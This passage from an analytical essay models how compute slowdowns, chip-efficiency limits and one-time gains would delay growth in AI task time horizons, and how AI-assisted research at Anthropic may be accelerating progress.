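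Chips can probably become more energy-efficient, but perhaps not by enough. For the type of transistor in nearly all of today's chips, *GATE* uses a limit of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a range from 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. At the central estimate, the system would need only 6 gigawatts, close to the 5 gigawatts that Nesov's trend implied for 2028. At the low end of the range, it would need about 190 gigawatts.

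If efficiency keeps improving 40% a year from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the low estimate around 2036 and the central one around 2046. These dates are rough, because efficiency depends on the length of the numbers a chip processes. The H100's figure is for 16-bit numbers, and if the limits refer to shorter ones, chips would reach them sooner.

Progress may slow well before chips reach a limit. In *GATE*, the growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to the distance left to the limit on a logarithmic scale, so growth has halved by the time chips are halfway there. If computing per dollar could improve at most another 10,000-fold and started out growing 1.4x a year, the 2,000-fold increase would take 48 years instead of 23, even if research kept growing. Epoch AI chose this formula for its simplicity, but real progress could stay fast for longer and then stop more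 abruptly.

The total size of the training run is further from a physical limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, says that runs above 10³⁵ FLOP would probably require radical changes, such as adiabatic computing, which recovers some of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. Nesov's second increase ends at about 10³² FLOP, a thousand times lower.

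Delays inside the training system could limit training runs sooner. Training consists of many steps that must run one after another, and larger models need more of them. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond some point this makes training less efficient. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that with modern hardware, these delays would cap training runs at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more. The low end of that estimate is 60 times Nesov's projection for 2028, and compute would reach it around 2040 if it grew 1.4x a year from then. Faster connections between chips, longer training runs or different training methods could raise the cap.

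### More one-time gains, and a trend that may consist of them

Besides using cheaper chips, developers can still make some one-time gains. In Nesov's later estimates, a company that spends $200 billion on a new system every two years would spend $140 billion on computing hardware and $60 billion on buildings, power and cooling. Once it can put new chips into existing buildings, it can spend the full $200 billion on hardware and get 1.43 times as much. Lengthening training runs to nine months multiplies compute by another 2.6. Runs could become longer still if chips and methods improve more slowly, since developers would gain less by waiting for better ones.

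Together with the 1.49x gain from Nvidia's margin, these changes would raise compute about 5.5-fold. That equals five years of growth at 1.4x a year, or more than nine years at 1.2x. One-time gains therefore replace more years of growth when growth is slower, but they don't raise the growth rate.

However, past progress in chips may itself have come from a series of such gains, as Nesov suspected. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that shorter number formats and tensor cores (circuits specialised for AI arithmetic) improved performance beyond the 36% yearly trend. Developers can adopt tensor cores only once, and they can halve the length of numbers only four times in going from 16 bits to one. Nesov's later projections already assume 8 bits, which is the first of those halvings.

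On this view, a forecast of 1.4x a year assumes that engineers will keep finding new one-time gains at the old pace. Another 2,000-fold increase takes eleven doublings. If each halving of number length doubles speed, shorter numbers could supply at most three of those doublings, and probably fewer, since models may not train well on numbers of one or two bits.

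## What each kind of slowdown would do to AI progress

A shortfall in training compute slows AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on compute. Developers need compute to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better training methods. A slump would reduce both uses, but developers would keep the methods they had already found. Two models seem to disagree about the effect. In one, a single cut in compute causes a fixed delay, while in the other, AI progress runs at about a sixth of its speed for the whole period the model covers.

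### Why progress might keep pace with compute

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect that trend.

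In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Efficiency improves by the same kind of equation that described chip research, with experiment compute E in place of researchers:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra experiment compute speeds up research, and β, as before, measures how quickly progress gets harder. The result follows in three steps:

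1. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by ε%, the horizon grows at ε × (growth of training compute + growth of A).
2. When experiment compute grows steadily, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. If algorithms improved faster than that, ideas would get harder to find faster than new compute could make up for.
3. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of total compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, g.

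Together these give

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth of time horizons. The paper estimates ε at about 0.45 and takes λ/β ≈ 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. With compute growing 3.55x a year, these values imply that time horizons double every seven and a half months, close to the measured trend.

The formula holds only if ε stays constant as compute grows. If it does, plotting time horizon against training compute on a logarithmic chart should give straight lines with the same slope for models that use the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family uses nearly the same algorithms. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

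The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because all the Llama models were trained on the same data, which made the largest ones use their compute less efficiently. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

This is limited evidence, as the paper acknowledges. It covers only two families, and most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks. The paper also tests only the effect of training compute, so it cannot show how much algorithms depend on experiments. Some flattening remained after the adjustment, and a curve that allows for it fits better, with an R² of 0.972. If returns diminish like this, a compute slowdown would cause longer delays than the straight-line forecast implies.

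### Fixed delays and growing delays

In this model, a one-time drop in compute eventually delays time horizons by exactly as long as it delays compute. After a threefold drop followed by growth of 3.55x a year, both end up about ten months behind. The delay in time horizons starts at about five months, because developers still have their old algorithms, and grows as they miss the improvements that the lost experiments would have produced.

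If compute grows 1.4x a year instead of 3.55x, time horizons double every 26 months instead of every seven, so the delay grows with each doubling. The table gives the long-run delays.

| Increase in time horizon after the change | Delay from a threefold drop | Delay from growth slowing to 1.4x |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10 months | 1.6 years |
| 4x | 10 months | 3.2 years |
| 16x | 10 months | 6.5 years |
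| 256x | 10 months | 13 years |

Cheaper chips would also give a one-time gain. Removing Nvidia's gross profit would increase compute 1.49x, which would make time horizons about 1.4x longer, or half a doubling.

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029–2030 pace. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows.

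AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the 80% time horizon starts shorter, so more of its doublings happen after compute growth has slowed. One-week tasks at 50% reliability would come two years late, or seven years late with the curve that allows for diminishing returns.

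The delays for one-week and one-month tasks imply that time horizons would double roughly every 19 months in the slower, later period. A working month is about four working weeks, so growing from a week to a month takes two doublings, during which the delay rises from two years to four. Whitfill and colleagues describe the forecast as mainly illustrative, and its accuracy depends on OpenAI's plan.

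### A tenfold cut followed by a freeze

A 2026 analysis estimates that AI progress would become about 6x slower if an AI company lost nine tenths of the compute it uses for research and development. This is the median estimate, with an 80% interval of 3.5x to 8x. The analysis assumes that the company makes equal cuts to its experiments, automated research agents and final training runs, and that its compute then stays at the lower level. OpenAI's compute spending would fall by the same factor if the company had to fund it from revenue alone.

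The analysis treats AI development as one continuous training run. Capability, X, is the effective training compute that has built up so far. Each year adds the compute spent on training, T, multiplied by the efficiency of the software at that time, S. The growth rate of capability is therefore

growth rate of X = T × S / X

A tenfold cut in T immediately makes this growth rate ten times smaller. Capability doesn't fall, because the company still has its best model and can keep training it. As software improves, each operation adds more, so growth partly recovers. It settles at software's growth rate, which is also lower than before because the company runs fewer experiments.

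Some other models, including *GATE*, multiply all past training compute by today's software efficiency, which makes a sudden cut in compute hard to represent. Cutting the accumulated total tenfold overstates the slowdown, because it treats the company as if it had lost most of its past training. Leaving the total alone understates the slowdown, because each new algorithm then improves training runs from years ago without anyone rerunning them.

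The continuous run is also a simplification. Developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute, so the real slowdown could be somewhat larger.

Two quantities determine the long-run slowdown, N. One is k, the factor by which the cut reduces research effort. The other is β, now for software. To reach a given capability with a tenth of the compute, the company needs software 10/N times as efficient as it would otherwise have needed. Better software is harder to improve, so

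N = k^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

The AI Futures Model, the simulation behind the estimate, assumes that ten times as much experiment compute currently raises research effort about 2.5x, partly based on a poll of AI researchers. With k = 2.5 and β = 1, progress is √(2.5 × 10) = 5x slower. The slowdown would be close to 2.5x if ideas hardly got harder to find, and would approach 10x if they got harder extremely quickly. A 6x slowdown requires a β of about 1.7 or a larger fall in research effort. The median slowdown in the simulations is about 5x if the cut comes two years before AI can automate coding.

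The 6x figure is relative to a company whose compute and staff are also frozen, but at the original level. A freeze alone also slows progress a lot. In one run of the AI Futures Model, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delayed the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039, making progress about 4x slower. Stopping it at the start of 2029 caused a delay of only about a year, because the milestone was already close and the effect on algorithms had little time to build up.

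If the 2027 freeze came with a tenfold cut that made progress another 5x slower, automated coding would take about sixty years instead of twelve. Compute is very unlikely to stay flat for that long, so 6x is a poor guide to an ordinary slump as a whole.

### Why one cut can cost two years or decades

The two models differ mainly in whether compute keeps growing after the cut. If compute falls tenfold and then grows 3.55x a year again, both models give a long-run delay of 1.8 years, the time compute needs to recover. This delay does not depend on ε, λ or β. If compute never grows again, the company never makes up the loss, and each further milestone takes several times as long as it would have at the original level of compute.

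A funding slump would probably fall between these cases. With a flat budget and chips that keep improving 1.4x a year, the company would take almost seven years to recover. A long freeze would happen only if chip progress also stopped or budgets kept shrinking as fast as chips improved.

How quickly ideas get harder to find matters most when compute is frozen. If ten times the compute multiplies research effort by 2.5, λ is about 0.4. With the λ/β of 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use, β is then about 0.42. At that value, a tenfold cut and freeze would make progress about 3.8x slower, near the low end of the analysis's interval. Better software would make up for more of the lost compute than in the median case.

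These parameters are very uncertain. Most of the spread in the 3.5x–8x interval comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The tenfold-cut analysis puts the rate at perhaps 10x a year, while Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5x, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x.

### How long progress would trail compute

If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress would be obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032, according to the commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* who expected Nvidia's margin to mostly disappear before 2030. Developers take time to learn how to run much larger training runs, so they would still be getting better at using their newest systems after growth slowed. Returns from experiments on the same amount of compute would also diminish only gradually.

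The same commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Companies growing more slowly could also learn to make better use of the compute and staff they had.

Whitfill and colleagues expect a faster adjustment, with a half-life of months, because compute has been growing so quickly. In their equation, algorithmic progress halves 1/(λg) years after compute stops growing. This takes about ten months if research speed rises in proportion to experiment compute (λ = 1), and two years if λ = 0.4, as the commenter guessed. If compute growth slows to 1.4x a year instead of stopping, halving takes 1.3 years with λ = 1 and 3.3 years with λ = 0.4. Ignoring the adjustment is therefore reasonable only if λ is close to 1 and compute keeps growing fast.

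Because of this delay, AI developers' models would keep improving for a while after funding levelled off, so revenue might hold up long enough to bring some investors back.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Time horizons have recently grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend in the forecast. With a new set of test tasks, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Doubling every 131 days means growing 6.9x a year, while doubling every seven months means growing 3.3x. If time horizons always grew in proportion to compute, compute growth would have had to rise from 3.55x to almost 8x a year.

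Part of the change comes from the measurements. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. As models solve more of the hardest tasks, the results also depend more on how researchers analyse the data. METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the latest acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

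Epoch AI also found faster progress on three of four measures. On those three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* lists a slowdown in 2026–27 as one possibility; another is that AI masters benchmarks without matching humans in general. A slowdown becomes more likely once reasoning training takes up so much of the budget that it can no longer grow faster than the budget as a whole.

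Even temporary fast growth in the time horizon changes the forecast under OpenAI's compute plan. If the 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 131 days, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. With a 5-hour start, it would reach a month in late 2027. Both dates come before OpenAI's planned compute growth slows in 2028, so the four-year delay would not apply to one-month tasks at 50% reliability. The slowdown would delay longer tasks and more reliable performance.

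### AI as research labour

Whitfill and colleagues left research labour out of their main model. When they added human researchers in an appendix, halving compute growth slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6x a year. Research labour could grow much faster if AI did more of it.

METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5x to 2.8x) on its own version of an Epoch AI capability index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that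 share very uncertain.

This evidence weakens Todd's earlier suggestion, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR saw internal compute figures that Todd did not have, but outsiders cannot check its conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

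The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the estimated acceleration was about 1.7x without the newest internal models. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. It also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does much worse on real work. He found that the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend had implied.

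If AI does speed up research, it doesn't follow that compute matters less, because AI researchers run on compute too. As an extreme case, suppose AI did all the research labour in the appendix's model, and that the amount of labour rose in proportion to both compute and algorithmic efficiency. With the appendix's estimates (λ/β = 0.95 and labour accounting for 67% of research input), the growth of A would settle at

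0.95g / (1 − 0.95 × 0.67) ≈ 2.6g

In the original model, it settles at 0.95g. Overall progress would be about 1.85 times as fast, but again proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve overall progress. The similarity to METR's 1.9x is probably a coincidence, since people still direct the research at Anthropic.

The proportional result would fail if 0.95 × 0.67, about 0.64, were 1 or more. Each improvement in algorithms would then produce enough extra research to bring about another at least as large, and progress could keep accelerating even with compute frozen. Whitfill and colleagues assume this does not happen. Epoch AI considers it less likely if the benefits of the most important algorithmic advances appear only in large training runs, because even a very large number of AI researchers would then have to wait for compute to test their ideas.
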